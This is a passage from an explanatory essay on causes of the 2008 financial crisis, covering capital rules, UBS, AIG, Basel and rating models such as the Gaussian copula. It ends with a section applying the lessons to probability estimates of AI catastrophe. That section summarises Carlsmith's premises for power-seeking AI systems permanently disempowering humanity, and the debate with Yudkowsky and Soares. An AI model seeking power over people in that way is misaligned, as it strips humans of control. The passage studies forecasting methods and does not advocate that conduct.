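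The timing suggests that the rule encouraged some banks to buy tranches. But all the banks in the comparison faced the same rule, and most of the increase came from a group that included the largest ones, such as Citibank and Bank of America. These banks were already active in securitization and might have bought more anyway. The low capital requirement seems to have mattered mainly to banks that had another reason to be in the business.

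European banks also bought large amounts of these assets, although the American rule did not apply to them. Hennessey (2011), dissenting from the FCIC's conclusions in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Keith Hennessey*, argues that purely American explanations therefore fail, and puts more weight on inadequate international capital and liquidity standards. UBS is a good example of how those standards worked.

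### UBS and the trading book

UBS published a report to its shareholders on April 18, 2008, explaining its losses. Switzerland's bank supervisor, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, then investigated the losses itself and confirmed the bank's account of the causes. According to its report, *Subprime Crisis* (2008), UBS held about $50 billion of super-senior CDO tranches just before the crisis. The bank wrote them down by about $21.7 billion, roughly half of its total write-downs up to mid-2008.

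UBS held the tranches in its trading book, the part of a bank's accounts for assets it expects to sell. Since the late 1990s, international rules had let banks use their own value-at-risk models to calculate capital for this part. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found that the tranches needed little capital because their ratings were so high. UBS treated them as adding nothing to value-at-risk, so they were also missing from important internal risk reports. Salmon called this combination "lethal" in 2012.

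Other practices at UBS also hid the tranches. Reports to senior managers left out positions that UBS considered hedged, including tranches with protection against only the first 2 to 4 percent of losses. Most departments had no limit on the face value of their holdings. The CDO desk believed it could sell the whole $50 billion at short notice if necessary.

The desk had stronger reasons than saving capital for keeping the tranches. Like Merrill Lynch and Citigroup, it couldn't go on creating CDOs unless somebody took the top slice. UBS's high credit rating also let the bank borrow cheaply, and its treasury lent to every department on the same cheap terms. The desk could borrow on those terms, buy a little protection and record the small profit immediately. The low capital requirement removed an obstacle to doing this on a huge scale.

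A higher capital requirement would have helped mostly by making the trade unattractive, because even 8 percent of $50 billion is only $4 billion, less than a fifth of what UBS wrote down. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that managers knowingly took incalculable risks for a bonus, and the desk kept adding super-senior tranches in the second quarter of 2007. People who believed the AAA grades that firmly would probably have thought a stricter rule unreasonable. In its own report, UBS called its dependence on value-at-risk "inappropriate", according to the trade-press story *UBS report lists failures in risk management*.

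### AIG's capital-relief swaps

AIG's business with European banks mostly shows the effects of having no model, though it is often cited as another case of a bad model distorting capital. The 1988 accord did not distinguish between the risky and safe slices of a pool of loans, so a bank needed capital against the whole pool. But a bank that bought protection on the safest slice from another regulated bank could apply the lower risk weight for claims on banks to that slice. AIG sold this protection through Banque AIG, a French bank it owned.

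AIG's contracts on pools of company loans covered only losses above 24.7 percent on average, which leaves a protected slice of $753 million in a $1 billion pool. At 8 percent, a bank would need about $60 million of capital for that slice without protection, or about $12 million if protection let it use the 20 percent weight for claims on a bank. The German bank Hypo Real Estate agreed in December 2007 to pay 0.30 percent a year for protection of this kind. At that price, protecting the slice would cost about $2.3 million a year and free $48 million of capital.

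*Regulatory Capital Transactions*, an internal AIG memo (Habayeb, 2008), puts AIG's contracts at $379 billion at the end of 2007, of which $230 billion covered company loans and $149 billion covered prime European mortgages. AIG regarded the chance of having to pay as remote, so it negotiated premiums according to how badly each customer needed capital relief rather than setting them with a pricing model.

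Habayeb also gives evidence of the customers' motives. In early 2008, banks cancelled contracts covering $54 billion, even though similar protection had become more expensive in the market. A bank worried about defaults would have kept them. But Basel II required less capital for super-senior slices, so banks that had switched to it no longer needed AIG's help. AIG had a reason to stress this motive, since the memo was written to justify recording no loss on the contracts, but the cancellations are hard to explain otherwise.

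The European loans underlying these swaps were still performing well in February 2008. Other swaps, written on CDOs with mixed pools, brought AIG down. AIG reported that collateral demands on that portfolio had reached $16.1 billion by the end of July 2008.

AIG held both kinds of contract in one super-senior business, which made the total look safer than its riskiest part. In its *Targeted Review of AIG* (2007), the Office of Thrift Supervision, the company's American supervisor, put the business at $467.4 billion in March 2007, up from $360.9 billion a year earlier. The agency judged the risk low, partly because the portfolios were diversified.

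A cruder capital rule would not have been a simple fix. Ratings-based weights rewarded banks for holding tranches whose safety an agency had overestimated, but the cruder 1988 accord rewarded them for paying to insure tranches that were already safe.

### The warning of 2001

Embrechts and six others, most of them at the London School of Economics, sent the Basel Committee their warning in May 2001, while Basel II was still a proposal. *An Academic Response to Basel II* (Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues, 2001) objected to rating agencies and to models that understated the risk of prices falling together. It also criticised the idea that a bank can measure risk like the weather, which a forecast doesn't change. A bank that sells because its model shows more risk pushes prices down, and if other banks use similar models, they sell as well.

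They gave the example of October 1998, when the dollar fell from 131 yen to 112 in two days. Many banks and hedge funds had borrowed yen to buy dollar assets, and when the dollar weakened they all tried to reverse the trade at the same time. The losses on CDO tranches in May 2005 followed much the same pattern.

Daníelsson and colleagues also described a weakness of value-at-risk that closely fits the UBS case. Value-at-risk is a single point on the distribution of losses, and it is the same whether the worst loss beyond that point is slightly larger or a hundred times larger. A bank can therefore legally reduce the capital it must hold by moving its risk further into the tail. They mentioned options as a way to do this, and a super-senior tranche has the same effect.

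They also feared that capital rules based on risk estimates would make recessions worse. Under the formula that the Committee later adopted, if a recession leads a bank to raise its estimate of a company's default probability from 1 to 2 percent, the capital required for a two-and-a-half-year loan rises from 7.4 to 9.2 percent of the loan. The bank then needs about a quarter more capital while losses are using up what it has, and the easiest response is to lend less.

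"Reconsider before it is too late", they wrote. Their warning was good. The crisis bore out their criticism of value-at-risk and credit ratings, which were already part of existing rules, but it did not test Basel II itself, which had hardly come into force. They did not discuss CDOs or single out the Gaussian copula. When officials began calling for a review of the new rules before banks had fully adopted them, Wood's *Basel II backlash* quoted Charles Goodhart, one of the seven, among others.

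### What changed after the crisis

Regulators changed the treatment of tranches much more than they changed the formula. In 2009 the Basel Committee doubled the standard weight for a AAA-rated tranche of a CDO made from other tranches, from 20 to 40 percent. It also largely stopped banks from using value-at-risk alone to set capital for securitized assets in the trading book, a change that would have directly affected UBS's holdings. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules.

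Basel III, the next agreement, kept Vasicek's formula, with the same one-in-1,000 standard and dependence pattern, but raised ρ by a quarter for loans to large financial institutions, because the crisis had shown how closely their fortunes were linked. It also required banks to hold more capital from shareholders and added a leverage ratio, a minimum level of capital that doesn't depend on risk estimates. The ratio gives some protection if the estimates are wrong, whatever the reason.

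A further revision in 2017 limited how much capital a bank can save by using its own estimates. Once the change is fully in force, a bank's risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5 percent of the figure under the standard weights. Suppose a bank makes only two-and-a-half-year loans to companies with a default probability of 0.1 percent, and the standard weight for these loans is 100 percent. The formula requires capital equal to 2.4 percent of the loans, but the floor raises this to 5.8 percent.

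The European Union began to apply this revision in January 2025, with a floor of 50 percent that rises to 55 percent in 2026 and reaches 72.5 percent in 2030. Britain set January 2027 as its starting date. American regulators proposed in 2023 to stop large banks from using their own models for credit risk, then began revising the plan after strong industry opposition. The Basel Committee still listed its 2005 note on the formula as current in August 2026.

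## Whether the crisis would have happened without the model

Bank capital rules let banks hold less capital against AAA-rated securities, however an agency had arrived at the rating. The agencies rated mortgage-backed securities without the Gaussian copula or any other formula for default correlation, so these securities are a useful comparison with the collateralized debt obligations built from them. The mortgages, the agencies and the fall in house prices were the same for both.

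### Mortgage securities without the formula

The mortgage groups badly misjudged BBB securities, but their AAA grades were much more accurate. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, tracked private mortgage securities (those not guaranteed by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac) issued up to 2008. By the end of 2013, the AAA securities had lost an average of 2.3 percent.

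ABS CDOs did far worse. *Collateral Damage* (Cordell, Huang and Williams, 2011) estimated that they would eventually lose $420 billion, or 65 percent of the amount issued. About 80 percent of a typical ABS CDO was rated AAA, so at that loss rate the AAA tranches would lose more than half their value even if everything below them were wiped out.

AAA mortgage securities did harm even though their final losses were small, because their market prices fell by much more than those losses during the panic, and banks had to report those prices. But most of the AAA grades that turned out to be badly wrong came from the second layer, where the agencies did use the copula.

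Clustered defaults had also ruined mortgage investors long before anybody modeled them. Snowden (1995), in *Mortgage Securitization in the United States*, describes companies in the 1880s that sold investors in the eastern states and Europe bonds backed by western farm mortgages. The farms had different owners but faced the same droughts and crop prices, so many farmers defaulted together. Most of the companies failed in the 1890s.

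### How much the CDOs added

In October 2008, at the height of the crisis, the International Monetary Fund estimated total losses at $1.4 trillion, according to MacKenzie. ABS CDOs accounted for $290 billion of that, about a fifth, which made them the largest single category.

The case against the formula is strongest if we assume that, without it, the agencies would have refused to rate ABS CDOs at all. Even then, total losses might have fallen by more or less than the $290 billion the CDOs lost. Other investors would still have lost money on the BBB mortgage securities, though less than the CDOs did, because synthetic CDOs could refer to the same bond many times. Cordell and colleagues found that $64 billion of BBB subprime bonds had become $140 billion of CDO assets in this way. On the other hand, lenders would have had more trouble selling their riskiest mortgages without CDOs to buy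 the lower tranches, so losses on other mortgage securities might have been smaller too.

This is good evidence that banks would have lost less without ABS CDOs ($L_0 < L$ in the earlier notation). It doesn't establish that their losses would have been too small to start the crisis ($L_0 < T$), which the *Wired* headline requires. Removing the whole $290 billion still leaves about $1.1 trillion of losses, and nobody knows how large a loss it took to start the crisis. The answer also differs by firm. ABS CDOs accounted for about half of AIG's write-downs and an even larger share of Citigroup's, so both firms would have been much stronger without them. Lehman Brothers had hardly any and might have failed anyway.

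### Moody's and the binomial method

Without the copula, the rating agencies would probably have used another method rather than turn away CDO business, which earned them high fees. Moody's already had the older binomial method, which treated a pool as a small number of independent assets (its diversity score). Gary Witt, the manager in charge of most of Moody's ABS CDO ratings at the time, told the FCIC that Moody's kept using this method for ABS CDOs until June 2005, a year after releasing its copula program (Witt 2010, *Statement of Gary Witt*).

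The binomial method was generally more lenient than the Gaussian copula for the top tranches, though it should have been stricter if the copula was to blame. Moody's assumed a default correlation of 0.14 between two subprime securities, which limited the diversity score of a purely subprime pool to about 7, however many securities it held. If each asset has a 5 percent chance of default, the binomial method gives a 0.38 percent chance that more than 30 percent of the pool defaults, meaning at least 3 of 7 assets. For a large pool, a Gaussian copula with the same default correlation, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.39, gives a 2.4 percent chance.

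Moody's partly compensated by raising the default probabilities it used for high grades. Witt's comparison includes this adjustment. For a tranche protected against the first 19 percent of losses, both methods gave an expected loss of about 0.02 percent. With protection against the first 21 percent, the copula gave 0.011 percent and the binomial method 0.005 percent.

The binomial method also relied on doubtful correlations. Witt understood them to be educated guesses, because so few securities had defaulted. They included a default correlation of just 0.03 between prime and subprime mortgage securities, even though a national fall in house prices would affect both.

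The older method also did not stop pools from becoming concentrated in mortgages. The average diversity score of the ABS CDOs that bought lower-rated securities fell from 17 in 2003 to 14 in 2004. It did not deter investors either, as the extra interest they demanded on the AAA tranches fell from over 0.60 percentage points in 2003 to under 0.30 by June 2005, before Moody's switched methods.

Witt rejects the idea that Moody's could have prevented the boom in subprime CDOs by keeping the binomial method. He had his own record to defend, but he had no obvious reason to overstate the copula's merits, since he disliked its thin tails and had proposed a different replacement for the binomial method, which his superiors turned down. He concedes that the copula may have lowered standards for the minority of ABS CDOs that bought highly rated securities.

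The comparison's one large flaw is that the market never had to depend on the binomial method alone. Arrangers usually wanted two ratings, and S&P had used a copula since 2001.

### Two models, one grade

That flaw allows another comparison, because both agencies rated many CDOs while using different models. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, collected both sets of inputs for 716 of these CDOs. On average, the agencies' default probabilities for the same CDO differed by 30 percent and their default correlations by 57 percent. The resulting AAA shares often differed too.

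In a larger sample of 2,790 CDOs, Griffin and colleagues looked at the tranches that both agencies had rated and at least one had rated AAA. The two agencies agreed on AAA for 96.3 percent of the money invested in these tranches.

Part of the explanation is that the agencies adjusted their models' results. When Moody's model allowed an AAA share 10 percentage points larger than S&P's did, S&P typically went about 7 points beyond its own model. When S&P's model allowed the larger share by the same margin, Moody's went about 3.5 points beyond its own. Griffin and colleagues call this catering, meaning that an agency bends its standards to keep the business. Rating shopping, by contrast, can happen even if every agency keeps to its standards.

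If ratings shopping alone explained the bad ratings, tranches with two AAA grades should have done better than those with one, since two agencies had honestly judged them AAA. Benmelech and Dlugosz found this pattern in the securities that ABS CDOs bought. Griffin and colleagues found the opposite for the CDOs' own tranches, although investors had accepted about 0.05 percentage points less interest on those with two grades. The studies also cover different periods. Benmelech and Dlugosz's ratings data end in January 2008, before many of the downgrades, while Griffin and colleagues' run to June 2010. Only about 11 percent of the CDOs in the later study had a grade from just one of the two agencies, so neither result reliably shows what a single grade was worth.

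In a press release on a lawsuit threatened by the US Department of Justice, Standard & Poor's (2013) defended its ratings by arguing that other agencies had independently given the same ratings to the CDOs in question. If agencies were moving towards each other's results, their agreement is much weaker evidence that the ratings were reasonable. However, Griffin and colleagues couldn't observe the rating committees' discussions, and they had to reconstruct Moody's model from its published documents. Some adjustments may have reflected real information that the models left out. But the CDOs with the largest adjustments later suffered worse downgrades, which is hard to explain if the adjustments were based on useful information.

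One of the earlier tests of misuse was whether the same people would have done the same thing with another model. S&P and Moody's largely would have, at least within the range of these two models. Both models allowed ABS CDOs a large AAA tranche, so comparing them doesn't show what would have happened with a model strict enough to deny one.

### When S&P overruled its own model

If a rating agency's ratings were worse than its model's results, the agency is partly at fault. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2009), Griffin and Tang tested this with 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. They did not name the agency in that paper, but they identified it as S&P in later work.

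For each CDO, the agency's model calculated the loss that the pool should exceed only with the tiny probability allowed for AAA. If that loss was 30 percent, the model supported an AAA rating for the top 70 percent of the CDO. Griffin and Tang compared this share with the share that actually received AAA. They also checked the model by running a simple Gaussian copula simulation with the agency's average inputs. The simulation's results had a correlation of 0.82 with those of the agency's model, while the actual AAA shares had a correlation of only 0.49.

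| Type of CDO | AAA share supported by the model | AAA share granted | Difference (percentage points) | AAA tranches downgraded by mid-2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate loans | 56.6% | 72.6% | 16.0 | 30% |
| Corporate bonds | 62.4% | 72.8% | 10.4 | 24% |
| ABS CDOs | 71.7% | 79.8% | 8.1 | 79% |
| CDO squareds | 56.8% | 71.5% | 14.7 | 63% |
| All 916 | 63.4% | 75.5% | 12.1 | about half |

The agency's adjustments were largest for the CDOs with the smallest AAA shares under the model. In the lowest fifth, the model supported AAA ratings for 42.6 percent of the CDOs' value, but the agency granted them for 69.4 percent. In the highest fifth, the average adjustment was close to zero. The manager's experience, insurance and other features that agencies say they consider explained almost none of the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more downgrades, so the model's direct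 output was a better guide to later performance than the agency's final decision.

The adjustments do not appear to be explained by S&P's separate analysis of each CDO's cash flows, which allowed for interest payments and recoveries after default and so might have justified a larger AAA tranche. Griffin and Tang had the results of that analysis for 408 CDOs. If it explained the adjustments, the CDOs with the most protection in the cash-flow analysis should have had the largest ones, but they tended to have smaller ones. Griffin and Tang acknowledge that some unobserved factor might still be responsible.

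Griffin and Tang also found that S&P had departed from its published standards. Before April 2007, 91.2 percent of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's default standard for AA. Allowing for both problems, they concluded that the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating. S&P's departure from its standards was misuse by the test of breaking a stated limit, which S&P had set itself.

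*Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) compared two departments of one agency and found that the department that rated new CDOs made more favourable assumptions than the one that monitored them afterwards. CDOs that initially received more favourable assumptions were more likely to be downgraded. The monitoring staff had different financial incentives, and their stricter assumptions suggest that competent staff at the agency could have avoided some of the error.

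None of this clears the model of blame for ABS CDOs, which had the smallest adjustments and the most downgrades. Following the model exactly would have removed only about a tenth of the AAA total, and S&P would still have rated almost 72 percent of the average ABS CDO AAA. CDOs of corporate loans had adjustments twice as large and did much better. S&P's adjustments made many ratings worse, but the worst failures came mainly from the model's inputs.

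Investors also ignored warning signs in the standard models' results. *CDOs and the Financial Crisis* (2012) used these models to calculate how much interest CDO tranches should have paid, and found that it was much more than for corporate bonds with the same rating. A rating measures how likely a default is, but not whether it will come in a slump, when investors can least afford it. An investor who had used the copula to price these tranches, instead of relying on their ratings, would have had a reason to refuse many of them.

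### House prices, lending and borrowed money

Witt thinks the main cause was simpler, an assumption that house prices would not fall sharply across the whole country. He told the FCIC that nearly everyone in the market shared it. Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012) develop this view in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* They argue that investors and lenders understood what a fall in house prices would do to subprime mortgages but thought such a fall very unlikely.

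The best evidence for the view that the crisis would have happened without the model is a forecast that Lehman Brothers analysts made in August 2005. In their "meltdown" scenario, house prices would fall by 5 percent a year for three years, and subprime pools would lose about 17 percent. This was a sensible estimate of the damage, but the analysts gave the scenario only a 5 percent chance.

That forecast is also evidence against the ratings of ABS CDOs. In the subprime security described earlier, 19 percent of the deal lay below the AAA tranche and only 1 percent below the BBB tranche. A loss of 17 percent would spare the AAA tranche but destroy the BBB tranche, even if mortgage interest covered part of the loss, and this would happen in nearly every pool at once. By Lehman's own figures, the senior tranche of a CDO made from BBB securities therefore had about a 5 percent chance of disaster.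 That is too high even for a BBB rating, based on Fitch's ten-year default rates.

Optimism about house prices explains the AAA ratings of mortgage securities much better than it explains those of ABS CDOs. Someone as optimistic as Lehman's analysts could still see that the CDOs were unsafe. The agencies' two-step method hid this, because the CDO group never asked what a meltdown in house prices would do to the mortgages.

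Falling lending standards explain why so many borrowers defaulted, and the rating agencies' mortgage groups failed to keep up. Faltin-Traeger and Mayer cite work by Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery showing that the protection below the highest-rated mortgage tranches, adjusted for the risk of the loans, shrank by about 20 percent between mid-2005 and mid-2007. The copula played no direct part in this, though CDOs had displaced the investors in BBB tranches who used to check the loans.

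Short-term borrowing explains how losses on mortgages turned into a run on banks. According to the FCIC, Bear Stearns had $11.8 billion of shareholders' money and $383.6 billion of debts at the end of 2007, so a 3 percent fall in the value of its assets would have wiped out the shareholders. It was also borrowing as much as $70 billion overnight. Many kinds of losses could have caused a panic in a system this dependent on borrowing, so heavy borrowing lowers $T$, the loss needed to start a crisis. But lenders still needed a reason to panic, and ABS CDOs gave them one because they had produced huge losses at several of the largest firms and outsiders could not tell how much more was coming.

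The FCIC's majority combined most of these explanations. Its 2011 report concluded that the crisis was avoidable and blamed weak regulation, poor risk management, excessive borrowing and collapsing lending standards. It called the rating agencies "essential cogs" because investors could not have bought mortgage securities on such a scale without their approval. The other causes therefore acted partly through the agencies' ratings. The agencies rated the mortgage securities themselves without the copula, but used it to rate ABS CDOs.

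### Did the formula invite misuse?

People who blame the formula can accept all of this. Their best argument is that it made shared risk easy to underestimate and the mistake hard to notice. It reduced the question of how thousands of mortgages might fail together to one adjustable number, ρ, and there was almost no data to check it against. A rating analyst could enter 0.3 in a program instead of having to defend a written claim that "only 30 percent of the risk in these pools is national." Few investors knew the number existed, though raising it to 0.5 would have made many of these CDOs unprofitable.

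The formula also let the agencies rate a new product quickly. New issues of ABS CDOs grew from just over $20 billion in 2001 to $307.7 billion in 2006, according to MacKenzie. Witt recalls that the number of deals was growing by 50 percent a year, while his group had only a few experienced quants, lost its best people to investment banks and had almost no time for research. The agencies could not have analysed the mortgages directly at that speed, but ready-made software let junior analysts process one deal after another. As Benmelech and Dlugosz point out, CDOs were so uniform that any mistake in the rating model was repeated in many of them.

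One counterargument is that arrangers would have exploited any method the agencies accepted. They needed a AAA grade for most of each CDO, knew the rules in advance, and could go to another agency if they didn't like the result. Witt recalls that Moody's market share fell from 75 percent to 25 percent when it tightened its standards for securities backed by commercial property at the start of the crisis. On this view, a better model would have made little difference, because an agency that adopted it would have lost business to one that hadn't.

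This reply is strong for a single agency but weaker for the whole industry. All three agencies looked through to the underlying companies when they rated CDO squareds made from corporate CDOs, and that market stayed small. A demanding method could therefore survive if every major agency used it. But S&P sometimes granted far more AAA than the Gaussian copula supported, even for CDO squareds. In the fifth of Griffin and Tang's CDO squared sample with the lowest model results, the model supported AAA for 29 percent of the average deal, while S&P granted it for 76 percent. That group includes only about 11 deals, and some may have held mortgage CDOs.

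## Whether multiplying probabilities makes AI risk estimates overconfident

The rating agencies split one hard question, whether thousands of mortgages might fail together, into easier ones and combined the answers with a formula. People also use this approach, called decomposition, to estimate the risk of a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI). They list the steps that would lead to the catastrophe, give each step a probability, and multiply the probabilities. Some critics say the resulting estimates are much too low, while others say they are too unreliable to use.

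### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk. The paper estimates the chance that AI systems will permanently take power away from humanity by 2070. It considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as research or military strategy, make plans to reach objectives, and understand what they could gain from power over people. Each probability in the argument assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

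| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
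| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 percent. In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10 percent, but he gave no new figures for the premises. Small changes to the premises can double the result, such as raising each of the first five probabilities by 15 percent of its value (from 40 to 46 percent, for example).

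Carlsmith said his 5 percent estimate was loose, so quoting it as a precise forecast ignores his own caveats. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood. He also warned about three weaknesses of long arguments. People struggle to imagine having learned that the earlier premises are true, so they may treat the premises as less correlated than they are. Adding premises tends to lower the answer. And a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false, so the product is a lower bound.

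### The multiple-stage fallacy

Carlsmith's warnings refer to an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky's main example was an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, which gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to get through and gave him about a 50 percent chance at each, which multiplies to 1 in 64.

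By the following spring, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74 percent. This gap is better evidence against Silver's method than Trump's eventual victory, because an event with a 2 percent chance sometimes happens. If the markets were about right, Silver had underestimated how likely Trump was to pass the later stages once he had passed the earlier ones.

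Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy and gives several reasons for it. Forecasters forget to assume that the earlier stages went well, or don't adjust their estimates enough when they do. They also tend to choose middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look unlikely. And they overlook other routes to the same outcome. Arbital's encyclopedia-style article *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that Trump won so many delegates that he never faced a fight at the party convention, the sixth stage on Silver's list.

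Yudkowsky advises avoiding the method altogether. He also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance of reviving frozen bodies. Kaufman replied that his probabilities had been conditional on the earlier steps, and that he wanted more examples of how the method performs before anyone called it a fallacy.

### Two possible worlds

The rule for multiplying the probabilities of several events is called the chain rule. For six premises, $A_1$ to $A_6$, it is

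$$P(A_1, \dots, A_6) = P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1)\cdots P(A_6 \mid A_1, \dots, A_5),$$

where the vertical bar means "given that". Like Sklar's theorem, the rule is exact, and it holds however strongly the events depend on one another. If the product is wrong, at least one of the probabilities must be wrong. The product can also be right and still understate the total risk, because it covers only one route. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore adds a separate term for routes that bypass the catastrophe it analyses, such as a gradual loss of human control.

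An example shows how much the conditions matter. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, and nobody knows which is real. Each of six premises has a 0.9 probability of being true in the dangerous world and a 0.3 probability in the safe one. The premises are independent within each world.

Taken alone, each premise has a probability of 0.6, the average of 0.9 and 0.3. A forecaster who multiplies these averages gets

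$$0.6^6 \approx 4.7\%.$$

The true probability that all six premises hold is the average of the results for the two worlds:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9^6) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.3^6) \approx 26.6\%.$$

The forecaster forgot that each true premise is evidence of being in the dangerous world, which makes the next premise more likely, so the forecaster's answer is nearly six times too low.

| Premises already known to be true | Chance that this is the dangerous world | Probability of the next premise |
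|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 75% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.84 |
| 3 | 96% | 0.88 |
| 4 | 98.8% | 0.89 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 0.90 |

Multiplying the last column gives 26.6 percent, so the chain rule works if the forecaster conditions each probability on all the earlier premises. The later probabilities look overconfident to anyone who still has the original 0.6 in mind. Conditioning each premise only on the one just before it isn't enough, because the forecaster then uses 0.6 once and 0.75 five times, and gets 14 percent instead of 26.6.

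The example has the same structure as the one-factor copula. The unknown world takes the place of the common factor $Z$, and a catastrophe that needs all six premises resembles a loss on the top tranche. By the measure used earlier for loans, the correlation between any two premises is 0.375. Ignoring this correlation makes the estimated probability of catastrophe much too low, just as assuming a low ρ led to underestimates of the probability of joint losses in ABS CDOs.

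The same mistake can also exaggerate a risk. Suppose any one of the six premises would be enough for a catastrophe, so humanity escapes only if all six are false. Multiplying the averages puts the chance of escape at 0.4 percent, but the true figure is 5.9 percent. The estimated risk is too low if the forecaster assumes a catastrophe requires all the premises to be true, and too high if the forecaster assumes any one is enough.

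### Soares's criticism and Carlsmith's reply

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied Yudkowsky's argument to Carlsmith's report. He argued that people who try to sound reasonably uncertain about each premise will drift towards giving each one a probability of 50 percent. At 50 percent each, six premises give a combined probability of about 1.5 percent and three give 12.5 percent, whatever the subject.

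Carlsmith's own numbers don't follow that pattern. His appendix includes a version with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, whose product is 4.6 percent, almost the same as with six. This is only weak evidence in his favour, because he tried to keep the versions consistent.

Soares also tested himself and got a 77 percent chance of catastrophe with three premises and 69 percent with six. He took the difference as a sign that he too had failed to allow fully for the fallacy. But he chose his numbers quickly, to the nearest 5 points, and changing two of them from 95 to 100 percent would close the gap.

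The difference between Soares's 69 percent and Carlsmith's 5 percent is much larger and comes mostly from disagreements about AI. Soares gave 90 percent to the premise that safe systems are much harder to build, while Carlsmith gave it 40. Soares gave 95 percent to the premise that the problem grows until humanity loses power, and Carlsmith again gave 40. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 13, and these two premises together account for a factor of more than 5.

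Carlsmith also conditioned his probabilities on earlier premises. He wrote that the probability of his fourth premise "goes up a lot" once the second and third are true. In the shorter version, he lowered his probability for the premise about the difficulty of building safe systems from 40 to 35 percent because it no longer assumed strong incentives to build them. Nobody can check whether he adjusted far enough, because that would require knowing what a well-informed person would believe in, say, 2060 after watching several of the premises come true.

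In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith argued that some claims do require many things to happen. The chance of being struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark, shortly after winning the lottery, should be tiny. A good argument has as many premises as the claim requires, and anything that links the premises should become a premise itself. In the two-world example, this means first asking which world is real and then multiplying within each, which gives the correct 26.6 percent.

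Carlsmith was less sure what the linking factor would be for AI. There doesn't seem to be a close connection between how hard it is to make AI safe, how soon powerful AI arrives and how well society responds. But Carlsmith thought that if Yudkowsky turned out to be right about one of them, that would be a reason to trust him more on the others, so people's estimates of them may still be correlated.

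Soares also proposed describing survival, like catastrophe, as a series of steps. Suppose humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community. If these have probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, the chance of survival is only 22.5 percent. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without meeting all three conditions, so this argument misses other routes, the same flaw Yudkowsky had found in arguments against unlikely events. Still, a forecaster who estimates a 5 percent chance of catastrophe and a 22.5 percent chance of survival this way knows that at least one of the two lists of steps is badly wrong.

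### How much blame the method deserves

The chain rule is correct, but it requires people to estimate each premise's probability assuming all the earlier premises are true. A form with six blanks encourages them to consider each premise on its own instead, and the finished estimate doesn't show which they did. A rating agency's correlation assumption, ρ, was at least a separate number that an outsider could question. In a chain of probabilities, the dependence is contained in the probabilities themselves, so a reader who sees "40%" can't tell how much the earlier premises affected it.

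Expertise doesn't reliably prevent people from entering probabilities that are too low. Arbital notes that Silver certainly knew about conditional probabilities. If people who know the rule still make this mistake, the method is partly to blame, much as the Gaussian copula was.

The alternative is to estimate the probability of catastrophe directly, but Carlsmith points out that a short argument can hide how many separate things have to happen. A direct estimate also depends on assumptions about how events are linked, and leaves them unstated, so critics can't examine them. Soares could identify the premises he and Carlsmith disagreed on only because Carlsmith had written them down.

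### Experiments on splitting up estimates

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, tested whether splitting a question into parts makes estimates more accurate. They recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and asked them to estimate ten quantities. Some people guessed each quantity directly, and others estimated its parts and multiplied them. The table gives the typical factor by which the answers were wrong for four of the quantities.

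| Quantity | Direct estimate | Estimate from parts |
|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest, in bushels | 46 | 6.9 |
| US bank failures in a year | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 47 |

Splitting the question improved the estimates for five of the six numbers in the millions or more. It made them worse for three of the four small numbers, although only the result for Argentine immigrants was clearly more than chance. For that question, the parts were no easier to estimate than the whole, and people's errors in the parts were not independent.

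MacGregor and Armstrong warn that errors in the same direction "can be explosive" when multiplied. If two factors are each 20 percent too high, their product is 44 percent too high. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a later review by MacGregor, also says multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors.

Careful conditioning can account for correlated events, where one premise makes another more likely, but not for correlated errors, such as when a forecaster is too optimistic about everything. If all six probabilities are 10 percent too low, their product is 47 percent too low, even if each is conditioned on the right premises. A mistaken default probability affected a whole loan pool in the same way.

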